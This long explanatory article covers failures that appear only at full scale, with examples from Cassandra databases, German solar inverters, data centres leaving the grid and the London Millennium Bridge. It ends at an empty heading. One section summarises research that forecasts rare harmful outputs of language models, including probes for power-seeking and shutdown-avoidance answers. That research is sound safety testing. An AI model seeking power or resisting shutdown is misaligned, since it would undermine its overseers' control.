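# Failures that appear only at full scale or full load

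## What it means for a failure to depend on size

A failure depends on size when a correct test of one unit, a small copy or a small share of users would not reveal it. Engineers, programmers and governments face such failures because they can seldom test a whole bridge, data centre or labour market before committing to it. Instead, they test something smaller and infer how the whole will behave. The inference is usually right, but it is sometimes wrong even when the small test was done properly.

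A failure depends on size if it does not occur in a small test, even one carried out correctly. If an inspector overlooks a crack in a test beam, the mistake does not depend on size, because a more careful inspector would have found the crack. Cassandra, a database that spreads its data over many machines (nodes), has had a failure that does depend on size. *Scalability Bugs* (Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo and colleagues, 2017) reports that a customer who runs 50 nodes and adds 50 more has no trouble, while a customer who runs 200 and adds 200 more gets an unstable cluster. Whenever the cluster grows, the software has to recalculate which node holds which part of the data, and that work rises with the cube of the number of nodes. A cluster that ends up at 400 nodes therefore needs 64 times the calculation of one that ends up at 100. While the processors are busy with this calculation, the short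 status messages between nodes go out late, nodes mark their live neighbours as dead, and users cannot reach some of their data.

Checking Cassandra's design on paper would not have caught the bug either. Its developers chose their messaging method because it scaled well in theory, but the theory left out the time a node needs to process a message while the cluster is changing size. Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues found that this time ranged from a thousandth of a second to four seconds. They collected 38 such bugs from seven systems, and *Understanding and Detecting Scalability Faults in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (2026) has since examined 444 from ten. Both collections contain only faults already known to depend on scale, so they are good evidence of how these faults arise but can't show what share of all faults they make up.

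The observation is much older than computers. In *The Ten Books on Architecture*, Vitruvius tells of an architect named Callias who gave a public lecture in Rhodes with a model of a city wall, on which a revolving crane seized an approaching siege tower and brought it inside. The Rhodians were so impressed that they took the yearly salary of their own architect, Diognetus, and gave it to Callias. Vitruvius thought the model had misled them. He wrote that some machines still work when a builder enlarges the model, while others only look feasible when they are small. This distinction sorts machines by how they turned out, so it is little help to someone who has only the model. Predicting whether a machine will fail at full size requires knowing the causes of such failures, of which there are four.

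### Four ways in which size matters

**More chances for a rare event.** A Smart Bear, a company founder's blog, gives the example of a firm with 2,000 servers that sees events it never saw with 50. With forty times as many machines, a fault that used to occur every six months now occurs every four or five days, even though no single machine has become less reliable. Restarting a server by hand was adequate at the old rate but may not be at the new one. A small trial can estimate the rate correctly and still be too short, or have too few machines, for the event to occur. Multiplying the failure rate by the number of machines also gives only the average number of failures, not whether they happen together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) asks whether failures would be independent across hundreds of AI coding assistants built on the same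 underlying model. For a bank, ten failures in the same minute are very different from ten spread over a year.

A failure can depend on size because a feedback overcomes a stabilising force only above a certain size. In a restaurant, people at each table talk a little louder to be heard over the others. With few tables, the carpets and curtains absorb the extra sound and the noise settles. Above a critical number of tables, people add more sound than the room can absorb, and everyone ends up shouting. Multiplying the effect of one table by fifty would not predict this, because one table on its own causes no problem. A trial below the critical number correctly finds a stable system, but the result applies only to the number of tables tested.

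A failure can depend on size because related quantities grow at different rates. If every dimension of a wooden shelf doubles, its cross-section becomes four times as large and its weight eight times as large, so the stress from its own weight doubles. Vitruvius gives a carpenter's example in *On Architecture* (Perseids' online text). An auger can bore a hole half an inch or an inch and a half wide, but nobody can bore one a quarter of a foot wide in the same manner. That hole is six times as wide as the half-inch one, so boring it removes thirty-six times as much wood per inch of depth, while the carpenter's arm is no stronger. In Cassandra, the size that mattered was the number of nodes rather than a length. The calculation grew as the cube of that number, while the time allowed for a status message stayed much the same.

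Some failures depend on size because a large deployment changes its surroundings. One family can sell its house at the going price, but if every family on the street sells in the same month, the price falls, which the first sale could not have shown. Economists call it an equilibrium effect when prices, wages or competition shift because many people receive or do something at once. Similarly, a new app may run well for its first thousand users but overload a shared payment system when it has a million. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) uses the term "diffusion effects" for consequences of widespread AI use that nobody can predict by examining one model, including failures that cascade through interdependent systems such as financial markets.

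Broader descriptions of these failures are accurate but don't help much in choosing a test. NASA's systems engineering glossary defines emergent behaviour as unanticipated behaviour that comes from interactions among large numbers of simple components. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns of unsafe combinations of safe components. "Unanticipated" describes the engineers' knowledge, and safe components can be dangerous together for several reasons, each of which calls for a different test. The causes also combine. Cassandra's cubic calculation would have been merely slow if late messages had not made nodes treat one another as dead.

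### Vibration, damping and negative damping

Mechanics has an exact account of a feedback that overcomes a stabilising force, and the same equation serves for a crowd on a footbridge and for wind on a road bridge. A structure vibrates in certain shapes, called modes, each with its own frequency. The deck of a footbridge may bow sideways in a single arc, for instance, or bend into an S. For small movements each mode behaves like one weight on one spring:

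$$M x'' + C x' + K x = 0$$

Here $x$ is the distance the mode has moved from rest, $x'$ is its velocity and $x''$ is its acceleration. $M$ is the moving mass. $K$ is the stiffness, the force that pulls the structure back for each metre of displacement. $C$ is the damping, the force that opposes the motion for each metre per second of velocity. Damping turns the energy of the motion into heat, for example through friction in the joints. Mass and stiffness determine the natural frequency, which is very nearly $\sqrt{K/M}/2\pi$ swings per second when damping is light.

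Engineers usually quote damping as a ratio:

$$\zeta = \frac{C}{2\sqrt{KM}}$$

At $\zeta = 1$ a structure pushed aside and released creeps back to rest without swinging past it. Below that it swings, and the motion follows

$$x(t) = A\,e^{-\zeta\omega_0 t}\cos(\omega_d t + \varphi), \qquad \omega_0=\sqrt{K/M}, \quad \omega_d=\omega_0\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}$$

where $A$ and $\varphi$ depend on the initial push. The cosine is the swinging and the exponential in front of it sets the size of the swings. If $C$ is positive, so is $\zeta$, and the swings shrink. If $C$ is negative, the exponent changes sign and they grow. Energy gives the same answer: the vibration gains energy at the rate $-C(x')^2$, and since a square is never negative, the sign of $C$ alone decides whether energy leaves or enters.

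At a damping ratio $\zeta$ of 0.01, each swing is about 6 per cent smaller than the one before, and the motion halves in eleven swings. At a ratio of −0.01, the motion doubles in eleven swings, so at one swing per second a sway of one millimetre grows past four centimetres within a minute. To find the ratio on a real structure, engineers can displace it, let go, and record the peaks. For light damping, $\zeta$ is very nearly $\ln(x_1/x_2)/(2\pi)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are successive peaks.

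Friction cannot make $C$ negative. That takes an outside supply of energy, and Jenkins (2011), in *Self-oscillation*, explains how a steady supply can drive a regular vibration when the motion itself times the pushes. His earliest example is a model of the human voice that the astronomer George Airy published in 1830. Airy supposed that part of the force pulling the vocal cords back responds to where they were a short time $\tau$ ago:

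$$x''(t) = -a\,x(t) - b\,x(t-\tau)$$

If the delay is short, the earlier position is roughly the present one minus the distance covered since, $x(t) - \tau x'(t)$. Put that in and collect the terms:

$$x'' - b\tau\,x' + (a+b)\,x = 0$$

The term in $x'$ now has a minus sign, which is negative damping. As the cord passes through its resting position, the late part of the force is still pushing in the same direction as a moment before. The cord is now moving in that direction too, so a correction that arrives late can add to the motion it would otherwise restrain.

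In resonance, by contrast, an outside force repeats at the structure's natural frequency whether or not the structure moves, and the damping stays positive. Jenkins shows that even with no damping, a resonating structure's swings grow only linearly, whereas negative damping makes them grow exponentially. He attributes both the Tacoma Narrows collapse of 1940 and the swaying of the London Millennium Bridge in 2000 to negative damping, and Green and Unruh's *Tacoma Bridge Failure* defends the same view of Tacoma. A trial that uses a machine to shake an empty bridge at a chosen frequency can therefore measure its resonance, but it cannot reproduce a force that walkers or wind exert only in response to the bridge's movement.

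The equation also shows why a structure can seem safe under a partial load. Suppose the empty structure has damping $C_0$ and each of $N$ people removes the same small amount $c$. The total is $C_0 - Nc$, which reaches zero at the critical number $N = C_0/c$. With three quarters of that number aboard, a quarter of the damping remains and a disturbance still dies away. An observer watching for swaying would therefore see a steady structure, even though measurements would show that most of the damping is gone.

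Above the critical number, the linear equation gives motion that grows without limit, which no real structure shows. Jenkins points out that other effects limit the motion once it is large. According to *Nonlinearity in oscillating bridges* (2013), damping usually increases with the size of the vibration because the structure starts to lose energy in additional ways. The equation can therefore be used to find the point at which the motion starts to grow, but whether the structure sways uncomfortably or is destroyed depends on forces that the equation leaves out.

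### What each kind of trial leaves out

People use "prototype", "model" and "pilot" loosely for any trial that comes before the real thing. For a failure that depends on size, the important difference between these trials is what each one holds constant.

| Trial | What it keeps the same as the final system | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype: a working unit built before production | Materials, construction and function, at or near the final size | The other units, and usually most of the users |
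| Scale model: a smaller physical copy used to predict the full-size structure | Shape, and those ratios between forces that the modeller manages to preserve | Full size, and every ratio that comes out wrong at small size |
| Pilot: a trial of the real thing on a small part of the people or places it is meant for | The real measure and real people | The rest of the population, and any change in prices or competition that only wide use would bring |
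| Partial rollout: release to a fraction of users first | The real product in its real surroundings | The load and the reactions of the users still to come |
| Test at full load: as many users, forces or requests at once as the system will meet in service | The quantity of load | Often the natural behaviour of users, when testers generate the load; also slow changes in the surroundings |

A pilot and a partial rollout can look identical on their first day, but a pilot ends and somebody decides what to do next, while a rollout grows unless somebody stops it. The word "prototype" can also be confusing, because in texts on model testing it means the full-size object that the model represents. "The full-size structure" avoids the confusion.

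NASA's glossary defines a prototype more strictly than everyday speech does, as something that demonstrates form, fit and function at a scale deemed representative of the final product. For a failure that depends on size, the difficulty lies in judging which scale is representative. The glossary defines a smaller-than-full-size test article separately, as a way to check the mathematical models that predict full-scale behaviour. If those models leave out the effect of a crowd, even a flawless scale-model test without a crowd will agree with them. NASA also lets engineers test in a "relevant environment", the subset of real conditions needed to demonstrate the aspects of performance most at risk. This saves a great deal of money, but only if someone already knows which aspects those are.

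The agency's technology readiness scale makes the same distinction between levels 6 and 7. A National Academies Press volume illustrates level 6 with a new type of radiator that uses liquid droplets. Engineers would fly a small but scalable working version on a space shuttle or the International Space Station, because whether it works depends on the combination of weightlessness, vacuum and heat. Level 7 requires a prototype in space at or near the planned size. According to the volume, projects have not always carried out level 7, which is the step more likely to expose a failure that depends on size.

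Cost is the usual reason for testing below full scale, in software as in space. Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues examined the cheaper substitutes for testing a database at its real size and found that each can miss bugs. Test clusters tend to be ten or more times smaller than the real ones, so a bug may never appear in them. Extrapolating from four or eight machines fails if the symptom has not begun to appear at eight. A simulation checks a model of the program, which may omit the code that contains the bug. When a customer with more than 500 nodes reported one Cassandra bug, the developers assigned to it had no cluster of that size to reproduce it on.

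Full-scale trials will therefore stay rare, and someone with a limited budget has to choose among smaller trials based on which kinds of failure each can reveal. A well-run pilot in one town can still give no information about a wage change that happens only when the whole country takes part. The same pilot may, however, need only more time to reveal a rare fault that affects each user separately.

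## Working out what more copies do to the risk

How long a trial must run to reveal a rare fault follows from a short calculation, as long as one failure has no influence on another. Let $p$ be the chance that a single use of a product fails. Each use then goes well with probability $1-p$. Because the uses are independent, their probabilities multiply, so $n$ uses all go well with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one failure is the remainder:

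$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

When $p$ is small, the chance of at least one failure is very nearly $1-e^{-np}$, so it depends only on $np$, the expected number of failures. A trial long enough to produce one failure on average has a 63 per cent chance of showing at least one, and a trial three times as long has a 95 per cent chance.

A trial without failures also puts a limit on $p$. Set the chance of a clean trial at 5 per cent and solve:

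$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ trials with no failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty runs of $n$ trials would have no failures.

Suppose a company tests an app 10,000 times without a failure and then releases it to people who use it 10 million times a day. The upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, so there could be as many as 3,000 failures a day. A one-in-a-million fault would occur about ten times a day in service, but would have had only a 1 per cent chance of appearing in the tests.

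| Clean uses in the trial | Chance that the trial would have shown a one-in-a-million fault | Failures a day still possible at 10 million daily uses (95% bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 300 |
| 1 million | 63% | 30 |
| 3 million | 95% | 10 |
| 30 million | almost 100% | 1 |

Ruling out more than one failure a day takes 30 million failure-free uses, or three days of full service. The uses in the trial must also resemble the real ones. If a tester repeats the same ten actions a thousand times each, the result is closer to ten trials than to 10,000.

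### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

Testing at that volume is often too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to get more information out of a small clean trial. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Developers usually test such a model with hundreds or thousands of queries, while the public may send it billions a day. Because a model can answer the same query differently each time, the method uses the chance that a query draws out a harmful answer, which Jones and colleagues call its elicitation probability. A query that the model refused once may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand, which testers can measure by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to its words.

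Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include worse queries than any in the test. To predict how much worse, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

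They then assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of the three forms that extremes tend towards under fairly general conditions. In its tail, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest test scores and extend it to estimate the worst score to expect among $n$ queries, which is the score that only a fraction $1/n$ of queries exceed.

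Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, or $10^{-6}$, and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. With ten times as many queries, the size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value. On the straight-line assumption, each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two thirds again. The worst of 10,000 queries would have an elicitation probability of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. A developer could predict this even though none of the first 1,000 queries had produced a harmful answer.

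To test the Gumbel method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000. For the worst query, 72 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores rather than only the highest, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the Gumbel method, and underestimating is the more dangerous mistake before a release.

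Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation. When the researchers sampled whole answers instead, they correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether at least one query would produce harmful instructions more than half the time. They also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and their forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour elsewhere.

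The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. That assumption fails when attackers adapt their questions to the model or customers find new uses for it. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so a different sample of queries can change the forecast. Jones and colleagues tested jumps of up to about a thousandfold, but going from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion in service is a millionfold jump.

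Work published in 2026 has mostly tried to measure small probabilities more directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with outputs that occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times, which take too much computing to measure by plain sampling. One method it describes breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, and a few hundred samples give a rough estimate for each step. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes another efficient way to estimate the chance of harmful outputs, intended to guide release decisions. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts make a model use extreme amounts of computing resources, for twelve models. Its probabilities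 hold for a chosen reference set of prompts, and real users' prompts may differ from that set.

Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole deployment as $1-\prod(1-p_i)$, the formula at the start of this section with a different probability for each query. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the answers are independent. Failures in much equipment are not independent, because one event reaches every unit.

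### Solar panels that switch off at the same frequency

If 600,000 rooftop solar installations of 5 kW each fail independently, and each is out of service 1 per cent of the time, about 6,000 are out at any moment, give or take 150, and the grid loses a steady 30 MW. If a common trigger instead switches them all off together 1 per cent of the time, the average loss is still 30 MW, but the grid loses nothing 99 per cent of the time and 3,000 MW at once for the rest. Records of individual installations would show the same 1 per cent in both cases.

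Germany built something close to the second case. A power grid's frequency, which in Europe should stay near 50 Hz, rises when generators feed in more power than customers use and falls when they feed in less. Small generators on local networks had to disconnect when the frequency strayed, so that they would not keep a cut-off section of the network live and endanger people. Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, writes that requirements from 2005 and 2006 made generators on the German low-voltage network switch off immediately at 50.2 Hz. Solar power was negligible then, but by July 2012, when the government ordered a correction, Germany had about 31 GW of it, around 70 per cent on the low-voltage network.

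The German economics ministry's page *Grid-related ancillary services* cites an Ecofys estimate that about 9 GW of generation would shut down abruptly if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz in sunshine. The reserve for the whole European grid could replace up to 3 GW. That was the largest single loss of generation the grid's designers had planned for, two nuclear units on the same connection, according to *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), a study by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

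If 600,000 installations of 5 kW each disconnect together, they use up the entire 3 GW reserve. A pilot with 1,000 of them would have removed 5 MW. When the European grid lost 2,000 MW of demand in July 2012, the frequency moved by 0.08 Hz. In proportion, a 5 MW change would move it by 0.0002 Hz. Nobody would have noticed such a small change, because the frequency was sometimes 0.1 Hz away from its target in normal operation. The pilot's inspectors would have recorded a success, since every inverter (the device that connects solar panels to the grid) would have obeyed the rule.

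The rule was harmless while few inverters followed it, and even with many, the danger depended on the frequency reaching 50.2 Hz. ENTSO-E's simulations showed that losing 2,000 MW of demand would not push the frequency that high from exactly 50 Hz, but could from 50.1 Hz, even at typical demand. Operators had recorded about 50.1 Hz at midday in May 2012 with nothing wrong. In the simulated low-demand case, the inverters respond to the surplus by removing far more power than the surplus. The frequency then falls to 49.5 Hz, another common setting, at which over 5,000 MW more disconnects. The grid then has to cut off customers automatically to avoid collapse. That simulation assumed that Germany and Italy had finished correcting their older units. ENTSO-E warned that until they had, even cutting off customers might not prevent a collapse.

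ENTSO-E also used the model to find a safe limit. If no more than 4,500 MW of actual output disconnects at 50.2 Hz, the frequency stops falling just above 49.7 Hz and the cascade does not continue. ENTSO-E found this limit without a blackout, using an inventory of equipment settings in 17 countries and a simulation checked against recorded disturbances.

The correction was slow because it meant visiting so many roofs and barns. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), from the German body that writes technical rules for grids, counted about 315,000 installations above 10 kW, totaling about 9 GW. Small roofs on family homes were exempt, so the 5 kW unit above is only an illustration. The installations that needed correcting averaged nearly 29 kW, and about 105,000 of that size would have used up the reserve. One of FNN's solutions gave different types of inverter different shut-off frequencies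 so that they would not all switch off at once. Another used a curve that ties output to frequency. Inverters now reduce their output continuously instead of switching off, according to the grid expert Bernd Engel, quoted by the German news service Clean Energy Wire.

According to pv magazine (2014), the work on some 90,000 medium-sized installations missed its May 2014 deadline because so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers had to take part. By then the ministry had also found about 27 GW of wind, biomass and other plants that would shut down at 49.5 Hz, and the government prepared a second order for about 21,000 of them.

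### Data centres that leave the grid together

Data centres pose the same problem in reverse, because they remove demand rather than supply. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. Its *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reviews an evening in July 2024 when a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States. The line's automatic switches repeatedly tried to restore power, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. The protective equipment correctly cleared each one in less than a tenth of a second, but about 1,500 MW of data-centre load still disconnected from the grid.

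The data centres' owners explained that many sites count voltage dips and switch to their own backup power when they reach a limit, typically three in one minute. They then stay on backup until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip came sixteen seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load disappeared with it. Testing one of these sites with a single dip would have found nothing unusual, however large the site was, because the switch happens only at the third.

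On 22 July 2026 it happened again in northern Virginia, on a larger scale. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation by the grid operator PJM and the utility Dominion, reports preliminary findings that loose bolts had overheated a connection and a conductor pulled free. The protective equipment worked as designed. About 3,800 MW of data centres switched to backup power, the largest such loss PJM has had. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) gives roughly 3,000 MW, close to the size of the first of two waves. PJM explains that losing the first 2,970 MW raised the voltage, which then caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. The data centres in the second wave were therefore reacting to the loss of the first group as well as to the broken line. A smaller first group would have raised the voltage less and might not have set off a second wave.

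The grid withstood the event. Its frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, against a normal 60, and PJM restored the balance in about nine minutes. Power Magazine points out that the transfer succeeded inside each building, because the computers kept running. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres "should not disconnect from the grid" after a short circuit that the equipment had cleared normally. He compared them to the inverters of wind and solar plants, which had also come with overly sensitive settings.

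NERC has found the pattern elsewhere. In January 2026 NERC (2026) announced a review of cryptocurrency-mining sites, and a summary by PJM (2026) lists 26 occasions in Texas when demand dropped after a normally cleared short circuit. *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert NERC issued in May, concludes that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these sites. NERC asks them to collect each site's protection and backup settings, identify single events that could take many sites off the grid at once, and where possible test new sites at voltages 10 per cent above and below normal. The companies had to report back by August, but NERC cannot penalise them for not taking these actions.

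Wharton expects NERC to submit its first binding standards for these sites by the end of 2026. They will cover connection requirements and data. The minimum disturbance that a data centre must withstand without disconnecting should follow in 2027. Henry reports that a draft NERC paper recommends basing that minimum on requirements already adopted in Texas.

### What a partial rollout can reveal

A partial rollout is a good way to find independent faults. If 1 per cent of users receive a new version and between them use it 100,000 times a day, a one-in-a-million fault has a 95 per cent chance of appearing within a month. In that time it will cause about three failures, compared with about 300 in a full release. Finding a rarer fault takes a longer rollout or a larger share of users.

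More time does much less to expose a common trigger. The triggering event, such as a frequency of 50.2 Hz, may not occur during the rollout, and if it occurs while few units are in place, the loss may be too small to notice. In Northern Virginia, growth revealed the problem in time because a lightning arrester happened to fail in July 2024, when the region had enough data centres for operators to notice that they had disconnected but too few for the loss to endanger the grid. Even with that warning, the loss two years later was about two and a half times as large.

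An engineer can check the shared rule with one unit and some arithmetic. They find the outside signal that makes the unit stop, count how many others have the same setting, and compare their combined capacity with the reserve. If the inverters are 5 kW each and the reserve is 3 GW, losing 600,000 at once would use up the reserve. Engineers could have calculated this in 2005, when solar power was still negligible and years before a rollout could have shown the problem. A pilot can also reveal the risk if its engineers create the trigger on purpose. When 1,000 inverters receive a 50.2 Hz signal, all of them switch off. This removes only 5 MW, but it shows that a much larger fleet with the same setting would also switch off together. The same check applies to programs that all retry a failed request at the same moment, and to the many users who rely on a single AI model.

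Inspection depends on somebody knowing the settings. When ENTSO-E widened its inventory in 2014 to include small thermal, hydro and cogeneration plants, it found more capacity at risk than earlier counts had shown. NERC learned of the three-dip rule from the data centres' owners after the first 1,500 MW had disconnected. If the common trigger is a mistake in shared software rather than a chosen setting, there may be no written rule to inspect, and engineers have to look for the mistake by exposing many units to the same unusual conditions at once.

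## Finding the crowd size that made the London Millennium Bridge sway

Engineers measured the crowd size that made the London Millennium Bridge sway by having more and more people walk on it until the swaying began. They ran this test only after the bridge had swayed in public. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by two engineers from Arup, which engineered the bridge, describes a shallow suspension footbridge across the Thames. It is 333 m long, with a north span of 81 m, a centre span of 144 m and a south span of 108 m.

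The bridge opened on 10 June 2000. Up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, with as many as 2,000 on the deck at once, a peak density of 1.3 to 1.5 people per square metre. When the deck was crowded, it swayed from side to side by about 70 mm on the centre span and 50 mm on the south span, according to *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues, 2005). The American Institute of Steel Construction's *Dynamic Results* (2002) gives a peak sideways acceleration of 0.25 g. Many people had trouble walking and held on to the balustrades, which kept the sway from growing further. The swaying died down whenever the crowd thinned out or stood still. The up-and-down movement stayed within the limits the designers had predicted. The bridge closed on 12 June for 18 months, and Roberts, in *Lateral Pedestrian Excitation of Footbridges*, puts the cost of the repair at $7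 million.

The south and centre spans, which sway at 0.77 Hz and 0.49 Hz, moved more often than the north span, which sways at 1.05 Hz. People walk at up to about two steps a second, alternately left and right, so each person pushes to the same side about once a second, which is close to the north span's frequency. To match the centre span's frequency, a walker would have to slow to about one step a second.

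### How hard people push on a moving deck

Arup's engineers found published reports of similar swaying, but nobody had measured the force behind it. In the summer of 2000 they had people walk over moving surfaces in laboratories at Imperial College London and Southampton University. They doubted that a laboratory could reproduce the bridge's exact conditions, so in July they also put 100 people on the bridge, in the first of several crowd tests.

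*Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* describes how the engineers worked out the walkers' force on the bridge. A constant number of people walked steadily over one span at a time, at a pace that resonated with the mode, while instruments recorded the deck's acceleration. The engineers already knew the damping force from earlier measurements. If the sway grows, the walkers must be adding energy faster than damping removes it, and the rate of growth gives the difference.

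The results fitted a simple law:

$$F = kV$$

In $F = kV$, $F$ is the average sideways force from one walker that acts in time with the deck's velocity, and $V$ is the deck's sideways velocity where that person is walking. *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, by Low and Burnton, also from Arup, gives $k$ as about 300 newtons per metre per second. When a deck sways by 20 mm to either side at 1.03 Hz, its top speed is 0.13 m/s, so each walker adds a push of about 39 newtons, roughly the weight of a 4 kg bag. People walking on a solid floor also push sideways at every step, but these pushes alternate and $F$ is zero. A test on solid ground would therefore have missed this force, however many people took part.

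The tests covered frequencies from 0.48 to 1.03 Hz, and the engineers found no lower limit to the effect. At 0.48 Hz, people walked in a snaking path, as passengers do on a rolling ship, instead of slowing their steps to match the deck.

### The critical number for the north span

The critical number follows from an energy balance. For one mode, damping removes energy at the rate $C(x')^2$, where $x'$ is the mode's velocity at the point where the deck moves most. The damping coefficient $C$ is $2\zeta\sqrt{KM}$, which equals $4\pi\zeta fM$ because $\sqrt{K/M}=2\pi f$.

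Walkers near the end of a span feel less movement than those in the middle. Let $\varphi_i$ be the movement under walker $i$ as a share of the largest movement, from 0 at the supports to 1 at the point of greatest sway. The deck under that walker moves at $\varphi_i x'$, so the walker pushes with a force of $k\varphi_i x'$. Power is force times velocity, so the walker supplies $k\varphi_i^2(x')^2$. For $N$ walkers the total is $N\mu k(x')^2$, where $\mu$ is the average of $\varphi_i^2$. The sway is on the point of growing when the walkers supply as much energy as damping removes:

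$$N\mu k\,(x')^2 = 4\pi\zeta fM\,(x')^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N=\frac{4\pi\zeta fM}{\mu k}$$

Low and Burnton give the same formula, with $c$ in place of $\zeta$. If people are spread evenly along a span that bows in a single arc, $\mu$ is 0.5. If they all gathered in the middle, $\mu$ would be 1 and half as many people would be enough to make it sway.

The velocity cancels out, so the critical number does not depend on how much the deck is already swaying. Doubling the sway quadruples both the energy lost and the energy supplied. A mode with a lower frequency $f$ has a lower critical number, everything else being equal. This fits the opening day, when the two spans with lower frequencies swayed more often.

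For the north span, Strogatz and colleagues use values from before the repair: a frequency of 1.03 Hz, a modal mass of 113,000 kg and a damping ratio of 0.0075. With $k=300$ and $\mu=0.5$,

$$N=\frac{4\pi\times0.0075\times1.03\times113{,}000}{0.5\times300}\approx\frac{10{,}970}{150}\approx 73$$

On the north span's 4 m wide deck, 73 people is one person for every 4.4 square metres. At the opening day's peak density, the span would have held more than 400 people.

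The same figures show why lighter use gave no warning. Each walker removes about 1/73 of the damping.

| Walkers on the north span | Damping ratio that remains | What happens to a small sway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75% | Halves in 14 seconds |
| 40 | 0.34% | Halves in 32 seconds |
| 60 | 0.13% | Halves in 80 seconds |
| 80 | −0.07% | Doubles in two and a half minutes |
| 100 | −0.28% | Doubles in 39 seconds |
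| 160 | −0.89% | Doubles in 12 seconds |

With 60 people on the span, a small sway still dies away. It takes nearly six times as long as on the empty bridge, but people are unlikely to notice the difference. The Arup engineers concluded in Ingenia that a bridge's good record below the critical number of people does not predict how it will behave above that number.

### Why published figures range from 73 to 165

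Belykh, Jeter and Belykh (2017), in *Foot Force Models of Crowd Dynamics on a Wobbly Bridge*, give the critical number as about 165 people, more than twice the result above. Both numbers are for the same sideways mode of the north span, but the lower one is a calculated threshold and the higher one comes from a crowd test in which the span visibly began to sway.

In that test, Arup's employees walked onto the bridge in groups while an accelerometer recorded its movement. *Low Dimensional Description of Pedestrian-Induced Oscillation of the Millennium Bridge* (Abdulrehem and Ott, 2008) describes a rather abrupt onset of swaying, after which people left the bridge quickly. The sway reached about 20 mm and would have grown further if the test had continued.

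Abdulrehem and Ott also arrive at 73 walkers. In their model, walkers fall into step with the bridge, and the calculation requires a value for how strongly the deck's movement affects a walker's timing, for which they had only an order-of-magnitude estimate. They use the same mass, frequency and damping as Arup's formula but describe the walkers differently, so the exact match is a coincidence.

Adding people in steps explains some of the gap between 73 and 165, but not all of it. Just above the critical number the sway grows very slowly, so more people arrive before anyone can see that the bridge is unstable. In the model by Strogatz and colleagues, the threshold is 148. With 164 people on the span, a small sway in that model would take about 200 seconds to grow by a factor of 2.7, which is longer than Arup waited between groups. The delay is shorter under Arup's formula because each walker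 reduces the damping more. Under that formula, if ten people joined every minute, a sway of a tenth of a millimetre would reach 20 mm when about 120 people were on the span, still fewer than 165.

Uncertainty about the damping could account for the rest. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) uses a damping coefficient of 29,251 newtons per metre per second for the same mode. That is about 2 per cent of critical damping instead of 0.75 per cent, and it would raise the result of Arup's formula from 73 to 195. Low and Burnton warn that designers seldom know a bridge's own damping with any confidence. They cite a handbook value of 0.003 for bare welded steel and a measurement of 0.004 on a new steel footbridge with stone paving. The critical number is proportional to the damping, so if the damping is off by a third,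 the critical number is too. For the north span, the uncertainty would not have changed the decision, because even 195 people is less than half of the opening-day crowd.

Low and Burnton report that the instability did not always start as soon as the number of walkers passed the critical number. It was as if people kept walking at random until the deck moved by some minimum amount, and then the sway built up. A gust of wind could cause that first movement, and they advise designers to assume that something always will. In simulations, Strogatz and colleagues found that the critical number also changed from run to run, depending on the order in which people with different natural paces joined. So if a bridge stays steady for a few minutes with 100 people walking on it, that does not prove that 100 is safe. Testers would have to keep the crowd walking for longer, and preferably give the deck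 a push.

### Did people make the bridge sway by walking in step?

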